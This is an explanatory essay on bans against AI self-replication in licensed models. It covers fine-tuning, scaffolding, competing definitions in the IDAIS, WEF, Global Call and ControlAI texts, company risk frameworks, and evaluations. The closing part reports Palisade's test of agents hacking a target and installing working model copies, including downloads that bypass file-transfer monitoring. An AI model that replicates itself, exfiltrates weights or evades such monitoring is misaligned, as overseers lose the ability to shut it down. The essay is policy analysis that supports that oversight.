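# Bans on self-replication in licensed AI models, and how the behaviour is kept from being rebuilt on approved models

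## Why approving a model does not settle what is built from it

Several proposals for regulating AI follow the pattern that governments already use for medicines and aircraft. A developer would have to show a public authority that its AI model meets safety requirements before releasing or selling it. Some of these requirements are outright bans on a behaviour. The AI researcher Stuart Russell (2023), in *Stuart Russell Testifies on AI Regulation at U.S. Senate Hearing*, proposed banning AI systems from copying themselves or breaking into other computers. He wanted any system that did either to be taken off the market immediately. He also warned that such requirements are "necessary but not sufficient conditions for safety".

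The authority approves a model, but the system that might copy itself also includes the software, passwords and computers that somebody connects to the model, perhaps months after the approval. Other people may have retrained the model in the meantime. A model can therefore pass its test without any cheating and still become part of a system that breaks the ban.

### Models, weights and agents

A modern AI model is essentially a very large file of numbers, called *weights*, that set the strength of the connections in a neural network. Training adjusts the weights over a huge number of examples until the network produces useful output. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars. Running or copying the finished weights costs far less, and anyone who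 has them can also change them.

The *base model* here means the model as its original developer submitted it for approval. Engineers often use the term more narrowly, for the product of the first stage of training. Other people can then change what the approved model does in two main ways.

Developers can change an approved model by *fine-tuning* it, which means training it further on a smaller set of data. A hospital might fine-tune a general model on radiological images. Fine-tuning changes the weights, so the result is strictly speaking a different model from the one the authority examined. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) cites research that put the typical cost of fine-tuning at less than 1% of the cost of the original training.

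The other is *scaffolding*, which does not change the weights. A language model by itself takes in text and returns text. Scaffolding is the software around it that lets it act. This software gives the model a goal, runs the commands the model writes, feeds back the results, keeps notes, and repeats the process. A model with scaffolding that takes actions toward a goal is an *agent*. Familiar products illustrate the difference between a model and a system. GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat window, web access and filters.

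A *downstream developer* is anyone who changes another party's model or builds scaffolding around it. There are many, from hobbyists to multinational corporations. When Williams and colleagues wrote in early 2025, the Hugging Face Hub, a website for sharing models, reportedly held over 900,000 models, many of them apparently modified versions of earlier ones.

How much a downstream developer can change depends on how the original developer releases the model. A *hosted model* stays on its provider's servers, and customers send it requests over the internet. Some providers let customers fine-tune a hosted model, but the provider keeps the weights, can watch what customers do, and can correct or withdraw the model for everyone at once. Anyone can download the weights of an *open-weight model*, so its developer has no such control. Websites can delete their copies, which will stop casual users,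 but nobody can recall copies people have already saved.

The word "licence" has two meanings here. In proposals like Russell's, it means permission from a public authority. (His own scheme would license the companies and register their systems.) A *licensed* or *approved model* is one that an authority has allowed a developer to release or others to use, on conditions. Developers also issue *usage licences*, which are arrangements between a developer and its users. Meta's Llama models, for example, can be downloaded by anyone but come with terms that restrict what people may do with them. A company could ban self-replication in the usage licence for a model that no authority has reviewed, and an authority could approve a model whose usage licence contains nothing about it.

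### What an examiner can see

Suppose an authority's examiners thoroughly test a base model on their own machines, with the tools they thought to connect, and find that it does not copy itself. Their finding applies only to that model, with those tools, on that date. Later a customer fine-tunes the model, a contractor writes new scaffolding, and an employee gives the resulting agent the credentials (passwords and digital keys) for the company's cloud account. The examiners saw none of this, and most of it did not exist when they ran their tests.

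Engineers in other fields will find this approach odd. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) points out that traditional safety engineering assesses a system in its context of use. For a self-driving car, that means particular roads, speed limits and weather. Safety work on the most advanced AI models instead typically examines the model before it has a particular application, for instance to see whether it could evade human control. The paper calls work on systems in context "downstream" safety and work on the model itself "upstream" safety.

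Some critics think it is a mistake to look for safety in the model itself, as the upstream approach does. The researchers Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue this in *AI safety is not a model property*, a March 2024 essay in AI as Normal Technology. Their example is phishing, where a criminal sends an email that tricks somebody into opening a harmful link. The email may be an ordinary message about an urgent deadline. The harm is in the web page behind the link, which is never shown to the model that wrote the email. A developer could make the model refuse to write phishing emails only by making it refuse to write any emails, including legitimate marketing. Narayanan and Kapoor allow a few exceptions for material that is objectionable however it is used, such as sexual images of children.

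Self-replication does not fit neatly under either the rule or the exceptions. Like phishing, it consists of steps that are harmless in other contexts, such as copying files, renting a computer and starting a program. But a ban on unauthorised copying covers the finished act whatever its purpose, which gives developers a definite behaviour to train against. *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, a reply to the essay, argues that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the system or the setting where people deploy it. That seems right for copying. Training a model to refuse to copy itself is worthwhile, but the model may be unable to determine whether the files it is handling are its own weights, or whether the machine's owner has agreed to the copying.

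The *International AI Safety Report 2026* distinguishes what a system is able to do (its *capability*) from whether it tends to do it (its *propensity*), and both from the environment in which people deploy it. Testing a model can provide evidence about the first two, but the environment depends on access and permissions that other people decide. The report gives the example of an agent with access to cloud computing, which may be able to start new machines or send its weights elsewhere. A customer service chatbot has no such opportunities, though the same approved model could be running in both.

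An examiner also cannot assume that a model that behaves well in the test will behave well elsewhere. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) warns that a model's compliance under one set of tools and monitoring may not extend to another. *Boiling the Frog* (2026), which introduces a safety test for agents, treats safety as a property of the "model operating through a particular harness in a particular environment" ("harness" is another word for scaffolding). Some experimental evidence supports this. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) cites an evaluation of 750 tasks that found that the design of the agent affected safety more than the choice of model did.

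Singhal (2026), in *The Conscience Fallacy*, draws the strongest conclusion, that no test of a model could show that a deployed system is acceptably safe. AI companies publish frameworks that set limits for their own models, and some laws now build on these frameworks. Singhal objects that they cover only a single component, whereas safety engineers regard safety as something that emerges from a whole system, including the people in it. On this view, a model's approval is weaker evidence of safety than it looks. Model tests still have some use, and Singhal accepts that keeping a model away from dangerous tools can lower the risk.

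Often nobody can see the whole system. Williams and colleagues note that downstream developers may know little about how the underlying model was made, so they can weaken its *safeguards* (measures such as trained refusals or filters that keep a model from doing what it otherwise could) without realising it. The original developer cannot predict every modification that others will make.

### Capability, behaviour and use

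An online shop might use an agent to look after its servers. When the website slows down on a busy afternoon, the agent rents two more machines from a cloud company, copies the shop's software onto them, starts it, and directs some of the visitors there. Human administrators do this routinely.

Now suppose that the agent runs on an open-weight model, which the shop keeps on its own servers and also uses to answer customers' questions. This time the model cannot keep up with demand. The agent does what it did before, except that the files it copies are its own weights. If it also copies its scaffolding and starts everything up, it has replicated itself, because there is now a second working copy on another machine. If the shop's owner had told the agent to do this on up to five machines, nothing is wrong. If the agent copies itself to a sixth machine, or to one that belongs to somebody else,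 it has done what the proposed bans forbid. The agent uses the same skill in every case, and nearly the same commands.

*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) tests a similar situation, in which an agent looks after a computing service and an overload can prompt it to copy itself. The report describes agents that disregard resource limits or instructions not to proliferate as especially concerning. The agent could also keep the service running by "in-place scaling", which means enlarging the existing service instead of creating a replica. A later version, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026), added an automated process that periodically shrinks the running services to reclaim resources, which puts the agent under more pressure. Both versions define self-replication as copying "without human supervision". That is not quite the same as copying without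 permission, since the shop's owner might authorise the five machines and then go home for the night.

A rule could intervene in this story at three different points.

A ban could restrict a *capability*, so that no approved model may be able to replicate itself. Companies already monitor this. OpenAI's framework, as Singhal describes it, treats replication as a capability of concern whether a model acts on instructions or on its own initiative. Examiners can test for a capability before release, but a model that cannot copy files and start services is of no use to the shop. A model that fails a replication test may also only have lacked a tool that a downstream developer will later supply. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) stresses that how close a system gets to the limit of its abilities depends partly on its "affordances", meaning its resources and opportunities, such as internet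 access or the ability to run code.

A rule could instead restrict a *behaviour*. Under this kind of rule, called a *behavioural red line*, an AI system may have a skill but must never use it to do a named thing, whatever the system's purpose. Russell's two bans are of this kind, and the shop could keep its agent under them. But any violation would happen in a working system after release, and a test before release can only sample the situations in which it might occur.

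Finally, a rule could restrict *use*, meaning what people do with a system and where they put it. The European Union's AI Act does this for what it calls high-risk systems by requiring the organisations that deploy them to follow the instructions for use and assign competent people to oversee them. For the shop, a rule on use might limit how many machines the agent can rent or prevent its credentials from giving access to the stored weights. Such measures could work even if the model's training failed, but somebody would have to check on thousands of shops.

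These proposals therefore combine a ban on a behaviour with an approval procedure that mostly yields evidence about what a model can do and tends to do. The people who later use the model will decide whatever the procedure leaves open.

### Why copying gets a ban of its own

Self-replication is a common worry about AI systems. *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025) compares the threat models of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. The three organisations categorise the dangers differently, but all count self-replication among the core capabilities that could make a system dangerously independent.

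The main reason is that a self-replicating agent can be hard to shut down. When most software misbehaves, the operator can turn it off even if nobody understands the fault, as long as the operator knows where it is running and controls the machine. Copying can take away both that knowledge and that control. According to *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026), "there is no single off switch" once an agent has left its original machines and is replicating. The copies are in different places, on computers with different owners and quite possibly in different countries.

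*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes the same problem from the point of view of an organisation that deploys agents. The copies keep running after the organisation's task has ended and the first agent's permission to work on it has lapsed. No party has the authority to shut all of them down. The organisation may believe it has retired the agent while unsupervised copies continue to do things for which others can hold the organisation responsible.

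*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) argues that shutting down servers becomes ineffective once a system can replicate reliably, and that copies better at escaping detection or earning money will survive and multiply at the expense of the rest. The claim about shutdowns is probably too strong. Every copy still needs a computer, electricity and, on rented machines, an account that somebody can close, so shutting down a server does stop the copy on it. The hard part is finding all the copies, and how hard that is depends a good deal on what hardware the system needs. A model that needs scarce, expensive chips can run in few places. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* predicts that containment will become much harder as capable models come to run on cheaper and more widely available machines. Experts also disagree about whether people could permanently lose control of AI systems,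 and some expect monitoring to catch dangerous behaviour in time.

An agent can replicate itself more easily if it is built on an open-weight model than if it uses a hosted one. An agent that uses a hosted model does not normally have the weights. It could copy its scaffolding to a hundred machines, but every copy would have to send its requests to the same provider, which could cut them all off. To replicate itself fully, the agent would first have to get the weights out of the provider's servers. An agent built on an open-weight model does not face this obstacle, because the weights are already on a machine its operator controls or are available for anyone to download.

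In case his ban failed, Russell would also require providers to build in a demonstrably effective way to terminate a system and any copies it had made, and to use it if they detect self-replication. A provider could meet much of this duty for a hosted model by controlling its own servers, but for an open-weight model the mechanism would have to work on machines the provider doesn't control and survive changes by people who may want to remove it.

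## What the bans forbid, and who has proposed or adopted them

Russell presented his two bans to the US Senate in July 2023 as part of a larger scheme. The government would set up a new agency, license the companies that provide AI, and keep a register of software systems, hardware and possibly large training runs. He thought this need not be onerous, pointing out that an American restaurant needs about ten permits to open and that roughly 50,000 restaurants open every year. Companies would have to prove their systems were safe, and a company that had to withdraw a system for breaking either ban might also pay a fine.

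Russell conceded that nobody knows how to write a rule that excludes exactly those systems that threaten human existence, so he listed specific things that no acceptable system would do, including copying itself and defaming real people. He also expected the bans to indirectly encourage research he wanted more of, because a company that must keep its system from ever copying itself has to learn how to make the system predictable and controllable.

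Licensing does little about people who never apply for a licence. Russell thought it essentially impossible to police the spread of software, so at the end of his testimony he turned to hardware, because only a few companies can make the most advanced chips. Computers could check each program before running it and reject any that lacked the required safety properties. At first the check might only look for a digital signature from an authorised producer, as many web browsers already do. Eventually each program would come with a mathematical proof that it is safe. Russell admitted that the switch would be "a huge lift".

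He still holds that companies must prove that their systems are safe and benefit people, as he told the German business newspaper Handelsblatt in the interview *Es ist Zeit, den CEO loszuwerden* (2026). He added that "safe" is fairly easy to define for an aircraft but hard to define for AI.

### How scientists and campaigners reworded the ban

In March 2024, Chinese and Western scientists met in Beijing for one of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS). Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Andrew Yao and Stuart Russell were among those who signed the resulting statement, according to Silicon UK's *AI Researchers In West, China Identify AI 'Red Lines'*. An earlier IDAIS statement, which appears in the Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy*, had already called for red lines that would trigger the immediate shutdown of a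 system and all its copies.

IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) lists five red lines. The first, on replication, rules out any AI system that can copy or improve itself "without explicit human approval and assistance". The ban covers making exact copies and creating new AI systems "of similar or greater abilities".

The Beijing wording is considerably stricter than Russell's version because it restricts what systems are able to do, while his would ban what they do. A model could therefore violate the Beijing wording in a laboratory without ever having copied itself in use. The Beijing wording also requires a person to help with the copying as well as allow it.

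To enforce the red lines, the scientists also proposed that governments register models and training runs above certain thresholds. Developers would have to demonstrate that their systems will not cross the lines, and a country's access to global markets would depend on an international audit of its rules. According to *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines*, the scientists presented the proposal to senior Chinese officials, who expressed enthusiasm.

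Russell and eight other members of a World Economic Forum council took up the idea in March 2025. World Economic Forum's *AI red lines* proposes three conditions for an effective and enforceable red line:

- **Clarity:** the behaviour is well defined and measurable.
- **Obvious unacceptability:** a violation is a severe harm and clearly breaks society's norms.
- **Universality:** the rule applies in the same way across contexts, places and times.

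The council members also wanted compliance to be hard, because a rule that a company could satisfy with a simple filter on the model's output would do little to improve safety engineering. Their red line on replication reads, "AI systems must not autonomously create copies of themselves." They added that listing a red line did not mean they advocated making it law.

The campaign group ControlAI has gone further towards a licensing law. Its *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, written after the 2024 AI summit in Seoul, proposes three licences: one for training a model with more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, one for operating a large data centre, and one for building an application on a licensed model. The regulator would grant the third automatically unless the application significantly increased the model's capabilities. This is one of the few proposals to deal directly with changes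 after approval, although the automatic route depends on somebody noticing when new tools have made the model more capable.

ControlAI would apply its prohibitions to small models as well as large ones. If a developer broke the prohibitions, a regulator could revoke its licences, delete its systems and pursue criminal charges. The proposal includes "unauthorised replication" in its summary of dangerous capabilities but has no separate entry for it in the detailed list of prohibitions. The nearest entry bans "environmental breakout", meaning a system's escape from the setting it is supposed to operate in.

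In September 2025 two non-profits, the French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA) and The Future Society, launched the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* at the United Nations General Assembly. More than 300 prominent people have signed the call, which asks governments to agree on red lines, with robust enforcement, by the end of 2026. One example the organisers give is a ban on developing or deploying systems "capable of replicating or significantly improving themselves without explicit human authorization". They credit it to the consensus of Chinese and American scientists, but their version omits the Beijing requirement for human assistance and the clause about new systems of similar ability.

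The campaign does not endorse this or any other specific line. It leaves the definitions to later talks between scientists and diplomats, which probably made it easier for so many people to sign. Details have been harder to agree on. The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks Athens 2025 Report* (2026) groups the red lines that participants discussed at one conference into seven areas, including loss of control, and notes that the specific lines did not have full consensus.

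### What governments have signed

No government has yet adopted the ban in these declarations. In September 2026 the leaders of 20 countries and the president of the European Commission joined *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), a statement that Norway and Finland had promoted. It refers to AI systems that had recently evaded testing safeguards and gained unauthorised access to real systems, and it calls for mandatory testing before release, independent evaluation and shared reporting of serious incidents. It does not mention self-replication. The United States, China, the United Kingdom and France were not on the published list of signatories, though the statement remained open to others.

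Several governments and AI companies then signed a declaration in Paris on 9 November. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine states, including France, Japan and the United Kingdom, and nine companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six states and ten companies. The lists differ because signatures were still coming in. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, although the US Treasury Secretary took part in the discussions.

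The Paris declaration mentions loss of control but not replication. The developers promise mechanisms to shut down model operations "within their control", so a company could keep the promise in full while a copy of its model ran on a stranger's machine. Russell's termination duty is much broader because it covers copies wherever they are. The developers also acknowledge the risk that people will remove safeguards from open-weight models, but they take on no specific duty to prevent it.

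CeSIA complained that the declaration is too weak, and Stanciuc notes that it sets no shared risk limits. CeSIA helps to run the Global Call, which had hoped that by the end of 2026 either the General Assembly would begin work on a resolution or a group of ministers would launch treaty negotiations. Neither of the autumn declarations opens such negotiations.

The European Union's AI Act does not prohibit self-replication, but its binding articles require providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks. Recital 110 of the Act lists models making copies of themselves among the risks that deserve attention, though a recital explains a law's purpose and does not create a duty on its own. The EU's voluntary code of practice for these providers includes self-replication among the capabilities they should consider. Providers therefore have to manage the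 risk, but they do not have to guarantee that the behaviour never occurs.

### How Anthropic and OpenAI moved replication out of their release thresholds

AI companies had their own rules on replication before most of these texts existed. Under Anthropic's first policy, from September 2023, early signs that a model could replicate itself were a reason to move it to a stricter level of protection, ASL-3. In October 2024 Anthropic replaced this threshold with a "checkpoint". One objection raised in *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, is that a checkpoint commits Anthropic to look more closely but not to take any particular action.

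The change mattered because thresholds could delay a release. Under the 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the company could deploy a model that had crossed a capability threshold only after putting the ASL-3 safeguards in place and reassessing the model.

The old threshold had been awkward to apply, however. Anthropic used an early warning line of 50% success on five tasks that would each take a human expert two to eight hours. A model passed a task if it succeeded at least once in ten attempts. *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, another LessWrong analysis, points out that these were not the replication tasks the threshold described. It concludes that Anthropic did not clearly change its policy, but may have chosen a poor test.

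The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in April relies on industry-wide recommendations, a safety roadmap and regular risk reports. The first report, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), came out in February and gives the company's current reasoning about replication. It lists "self-exfiltration", in which a model copies weights to an outside server and keeps itself running there, as one of eight pathways under the heading of sabotage. Replication is not one of the report's four categories of catastrophic risk.

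Anthropic gives several reasons for not worrying more about a model stealing its own weights. The theft would take a few highly suspicious actions, which monitoring would probably catch. The company had found no sign that Claude Opus 4.6, its most capable model at the time, had hidden goals that would lead it to try. An escaped copy would still have to buy or steal computing power, so it seemed less likely to cause a catastrophe than a model that stayed inside an important organisation and quietly sabotaged its work. Anthropic also argues that catching a model in the attempt might reduce risk by more than a successful escape would increase it.

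This argument is reasonable for a hosted model with closely guarded weights, but it applies less well to open-weight models, where nobody needs to steal the weights and the developer cannot monitor what the model does. Anthropic also warns that the findings do not automatically extend to later models, even similar ones.

OpenAI made a comparable change in April 2025. Its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, from December 2023, had covered replication under "model autonomy", one of the risk categories the company tracked. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* moved "Autonomous Replication and Adaptation" to a new group of research categories. In the second version of the framework, OpenAI promises not to deploy a model that is highly capable in a tracked category until it has built adequate safeguards. For a research category, it promises only to work on threat models and tests.

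OpenAI's reason was that replication did not yet meet its criteria for tracking. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* explains that a risk must be plausible, measurable, severe, novel, and either immediate or irreversible. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, a critique on LessWrong, objects that this defends only against dangers that somebody can describe in detail beforehand. That criticism seems fair here, because the main worry about a replicating agent is that people would lose the ability to stop it, whatever it did next. A framework that requires a specific accompanying harm will tend to miss this.

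The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* cites both companies' frameworks as evidence that developers have begun to put red lines on AI behaviour into practice. That may be true of cyberattacks and biological weapons, but the companies have moved in the opposite direction on replication. Copying their release thresholds into a licence would therefore not ban replication.

### Breaking in and self-improvement

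Most of these texts list the replication ban alongside bans on intrusion and unapproved self-improvement. An agent that nobody has given a second machine may have to break into one to copy itself. Researchers at Palisade have demonstrated intrusion and replication together in a test. A ban on intrusion could therefore catch some cases that a badly worded replication ban would miss.

How many self-replicating agents a ban on breaking into computers would cover depends on its wording. Russell and the World Economic Forum council would prohibit any unauthorised access to another computer. IDAIS prohibits only autonomous cyberattacks that cause "serious financial losses or equivalent harm". An agent that took over an idle office computer only to run a copy of itself might cause almost no financial loss. The example on the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* website is narrower still in this respect,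 because it deals with the uncontrolled release of agents that can disrupt critical infrastructure.

Self-improvement is harder to separate from normal work. The Beijing statement forbids it without human approval and assistance, while ControlAI would not allow AI systems to improve or develop other AI systems at all. Companies already routinely use AI to help develop AI. Anthropic reported in February 2026 that its staff used Claude heavily for coding, generating data and training models. Taken literally, ControlAI's ban would outlaw much of that work. A ban on unapproved improvement would permit it, but might also let a company automate nearly all of its research as long as an employee signed off on the results.

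### Four cases

The definitions look similar but give different results when applied. The table shows how four texts, read literally, apply to an agent that acts without asking anyone at the time. Anthropic's column describes a risk the company assesses, not a ban.

| What the agent does | IDAIS | World Economic Forum | *Global Call for AI Red Lines* | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copies itself to its owner's extra servers, under a standing instruction | Forbidden, because no person helps | Probably forbidden | Depends on whether a standing instruction is enough | Outside the description of self-exfiltration |
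| Starts a sub-agent on the same model | Forbidden if the sub-agent is a new system | Unclear | Unclear | Outside the description |
| Copies another model's weights to an outside server and runs them | Forbidden if copying counts as creating a system | Not covered | Not covered | Covered |
| Copies only its prompts and software | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Partly covered by a separate pathway |

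Whether adding servers under load counts as self-replication depends on what does the copying. Many companies use an ordinary program that starts another copy of a service whenever traffic passes a set level. If the service is an AI model, the program creates a second working copy without the model doing anything, and none of the bans seems to be aimed at this. If an agent decides to make the copy and carries it out, the same result looks like replication. The Beijing wording would forbid that even with the owner's permission, because no person assists.

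The Global Call's wording has a different problem, because it prohibits systems that are *capable* of replicating without authorisation. An agent that can copy itself with permission can generally also do so without permission, unless something outside the model stops it. Read literally, the ban could cover every agent that can manage servers. The drafters could avoid this by taking access controls into account, so that an agent without the necessary credentials would not count as "capable". But a regulator would then have to approve a particular installation of the model, rather than the model alone.

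**Starting a sub-agent.** An agent with a large task often gives part of it to a second agent and waits for the answer. The second agent has its own instructions but usually runs on the same model. No weights move to another machine, so this is not self-replication under the definition used here. But the sub-agent is arguably a new AI system of similar ability, and the Beijing statement forbids creating one without approval and assistance. Enforcing that ban literally would rule out a common way of building software. Russell's termination duty, which covers copies and any "derived active artefacts" that a system creates, is a better approach. It would let an agent start as many sub-agents as its task required, provided that shutting down the agent also shut them down.

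A ban on self-replication does not obviously cover an agent that copies another model's weights. For example, an agent that runs on a hosted model and cannot get at its own weights could download a different, open-weight model to a rented computer, give it the same instructions and notes, and leave it to carry on. The agent would not have copied itself, but the result would be much the same for anyone trying to stop the activity. Anthropic avoids this gap by describing self-exfiltration as copying the weights of Claude "or potentially another model". A legal definition could also avoid it by covering any new system that continues the old one's task, although lawyers would then have to argue about what counts as the same task.

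**Copying only prompts and software.** An agent on a hosted model that copies only its scaffolding again falls short of self-replication, and the provider can still cut off every copy. Such copying still deserves attention, though. Anthropic's report has a separate pathway for a "rogue internal deployment", in which a model launches an unmonitored instance of itself on the company's own systems. Anthropic considers this dangerous whether the instance has its own chips or is only software with privileged access to the model.

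An agent that runs on an open-weight model can replicate itself without copying the weights. If it copies only its software to another machine, and that software downloads the weights from a public website, the result is a complete working replica. A definition of self-replication should therefore depend on what is running at the end and who can stop it, because a definition based only on which files the agent copied will miss this case.

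### What "unauthorised" must specify

Most of the difficulties above concern permission, and the texts disagree about how much it matters. In the World Economic Forum paper, a behavioural red line applies even when the AI system is carrying out a human request, but the paper calls its example "unauthorized self-replication", which implies that a person could authorise it. The Global Call's wording requires only "explicit human authorization", which, taken literally, a criminal could give by telling an agent to spread across other people's computers.

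A workable rule would first have to state whose permission counts. This should include the person responsible for the agent and the owner of the destination machine. A regulator might also want a veto. ControlAI includes something like a veto in its ban on breakout, which applies "even with authorisation" if the regulator considers the access unsafe in its degree or scope.

The permission also needs to limit the number of copies, the machines they may run on and how long they may run. It should specify the model version, since a copy without the original's safeguards poses a different risk. It also has to specify whether copies may make copies. An owner who allows "up to five copies" probably means five in total, but if each copy inherits the same permission, the first round could produce 5 copies, the second 25 and the third 125, for a total of 155. A limit on the total would prevent this,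 but someone has to count the copies across all the machines.

It is also unclear what counts as approval. Anthropic found that most users of its coding tool automatically approve code changes and simple commands to run code. Even when people review commands, they appear to do so weakly, probably because almost everything they see is harmless. A person who clicks "yes" to a long series of routine commands may have approved a replication without knowing it. "Explicit" approval should mean that a person knowingly agreed to the copying, and another AI agent's agreement should not count.

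Finally, the agent needs a way to check what it is allowed to do, because it may not be able to tell who owns a machine or whether a permission has expired. If the rule makes the provider liable even when the agent could not tell, the provider has a reason to block copying unless the agent can show valid permission. That is probably the safest default, though it makes agents somewhat less useful to customers who want them to manage servers unaided.

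### Too narrow or too vague?

Some critics think red lines miss the main danger, because a system far more capable than people could do enormous harm through persuasion, business or politics without copying itself or breaking into anything. A list of forbidden acts might also give false comfort, because a company could advertise that its model had never crossed a line.

Proponents mostly accept that their proposals are narrow. Russell called his requirements necessary but not sufficient, and the Beijing scientists described their list as non-exhaustive. They answer that a short list is a place to start. The organisers of the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* describe red lines as the "lowest common denominator" on which rival states can agree, and they point to Cold War treaties on nuclear and biological weapons. This is a decent reply, because a ban on replication can be worth having even if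 it leaves other dangers to other rules.

Vagueness is the more serious problem. According to the World Economic Forum paper, several of its own red lines fall short of its three conditions. For example, it is hard to define what counts as advice on weapons of mass destruction, and countries disagree about defamation and discrimination. Replication is not among the paper's examples, but it raises a similar difficulty. Copying is not obviously unacceptable, because companies do it every day for good reasons. Banning only "unauthorised" copying fixes that but makes the rule less clear, since the same act may be legal on one server and forbidden on another.

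Proponents reply that experts can work out the definitions later. That is good enough for a declaration, but a licensing law can leave less to be defined later, at least if it carries Russell's penalty of immediate withdrawal from the market. A company whose agents start thousands of sub-agents a day would need to know, before applying for a licence, whether it was already breaking the law.

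## How self-replication is tested, and what current models can do

Evaluators mostly test whether an agent can make a second working copy of itself, not whether it is allowed to. They usually split the task into four parts. The agent must obtain a machine with enough memory and suitable chips, obtain its own weights, install and start the copy, and keep the copy running, perhaps by paying for a rented server or surviving an administrator's attempts to remove it.

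### Testing the parts one at a time

RepliBench, a set of tests from April 2025, scores the four parts separately. According to *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, a May 2026 study by the research group Palisade, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a better than even chance of success in 15 of the 20 families of tasks. The model had ten attempts at each task and had to succeed only once, which makes the result less impressive than it sounds. A model that succeeds on 7% of single attempts will succeed at least once in ten slightly more than half the time.

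Separate tests show evaluators which skill a model lacks. But evaluators set up a clean starting point for each part, so they don't learn whether the agent could have reached that point by itself. If the parts were independent, a model that completes each of four parts 80% of the time would complete all four in a row only 41% of the time. The parts probably aren't independent, because an agent can go back and try again, or make a small mistake early on that ruins a later step.

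Palisade reports that replication capability in evaluations by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, rose from 5% in 2023 to 60% in 2025. Those models are now several generations old, and the figures are mainly useful as history. They suggest that an authority that approved a model's successors based on an early test would soon have been wrong about them.

### Palisade's test of the whole sequence

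Earlier end-to-end tests gave the agent access to the second machine. In the 2025 study *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*, an open-weight model with 32 billion parameters (the numbers that make up its weights) replicated itself in 70% of attempts under those conditions.

Palisade ran most of its tests in two isolated containers, which are software compartments that behave like separate computers. One held the agent, and the other held a website with a single deliberate security flaw and no further defences. The researchers told the agent to break into the second container and install a complete copy of the model and its scaffolding there, then gave it no more help. A run counted as a success if the copy answered requests.

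The researchers did more than 1,000 runs with 22 versions of the instructions. The table shows the results for the first target. The Qwen models, from the Chinese company Alibaba, are open-weight, and the Claude and GPT models are hosted.

| Model | Runs | Refusals | Working copies | Success rate without refusals | Success rate in all runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 36 | 0 | 2 | 6% | 6% |
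| Claude Opus 4.5 | 43 | 6 | 6 | 16% | 14% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 40 | 4 | 29 | 81% | 72% |
| GPT-5 | 50 | 3 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 | 127 | 42 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 82 | 46 | 12 | 33% | 15% |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 124 | 77 | 9 | 19% | 7% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 26 | 1 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 31 | 0 | 4 | 13% | 13% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 59 | 11 | 16 | 33% | 27% |

Palisade's headline rates exclude runs in which the model refused. That makes sense for measuring capability, because a refusal doesn't show whether the model could have done the task. An authority enforcing a behavioural red line would also want to know how often the model refused. For example, GPT-5.4 and Qwen3.6-27B both score 33%, but GPT-5.4 refused in more than half of its runs, compared with fewer than a fifth for Qwen3.6-27B.

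The refusals were erratic. With the same weights throughout, Qwen3.5-122B-A10B refused in 62% of runs with the first target, none of the 114 runs with the second, and 78% of the 421 runs with the third. The researchers also found that refusals depended on how they described the task. An examiner who tested only the third target would have thought this model much more cautious than it is.

Palisade also recorded how far each run got. Claude Opus 4 took full control of the target in all 36 runs, but it transferred the weights in only 8 and produced a working copy in 2. Claude Opus 4.6 took control in 35 of the 36 runs it did not refuse, transferred the weights in all 35, and produced 29 working copies. The two models would therefore have scored about the same on a test of hacking skill alone. Nearly all the improvement in the nine months between them was in moving large files and getting software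 to run, which is ordinary system administration.

The open-weight models had a different problem because their setup divided the work between two agents. The first broke into the target and then started the second to do the copying. Qwen3.5-122B-A10B took control of the target in 30 runs, but in half of those the second agent never started. The researchers attributed most of the later failures to slow transfers or to the model running out of context, rather than to a lack of ability. A low score in this test therefore partly reflects the scaffolding, which the researchers had not tuned for the task.

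### Copying somebody else's weights

The Claude and GPT agents could not access their own weights, which stayed with Anthropic and OpenAI. Palisade put the weights of Qwen3.5-122B-A10B on the agent's machine and told the agent to install those. Claude Opus 4.6's 81% is therefore its success rate at setting up another company's model, an act that some of the proposed bans would not cover.

The new copy's abilities also matter. If Claude Opus 4.6 installs Qwen on another machine, the agent there runs on Qwen, which succeeded in 19% of its own attempts. The researchers included the hosted models mainly to estimate what open-weight models will be able to do once they catch up.

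In most successful runs, the agent copied the weights directly from its own machine. In some, it worked out without any suggestion that the weights were available on the public website Hugging Face, and downloaded them from there. Claude Opus 4.6 did this most often. An inspector watching for large files leaving the first machine would have missed these downloads, although the result was the same.

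### From one copy to a chain

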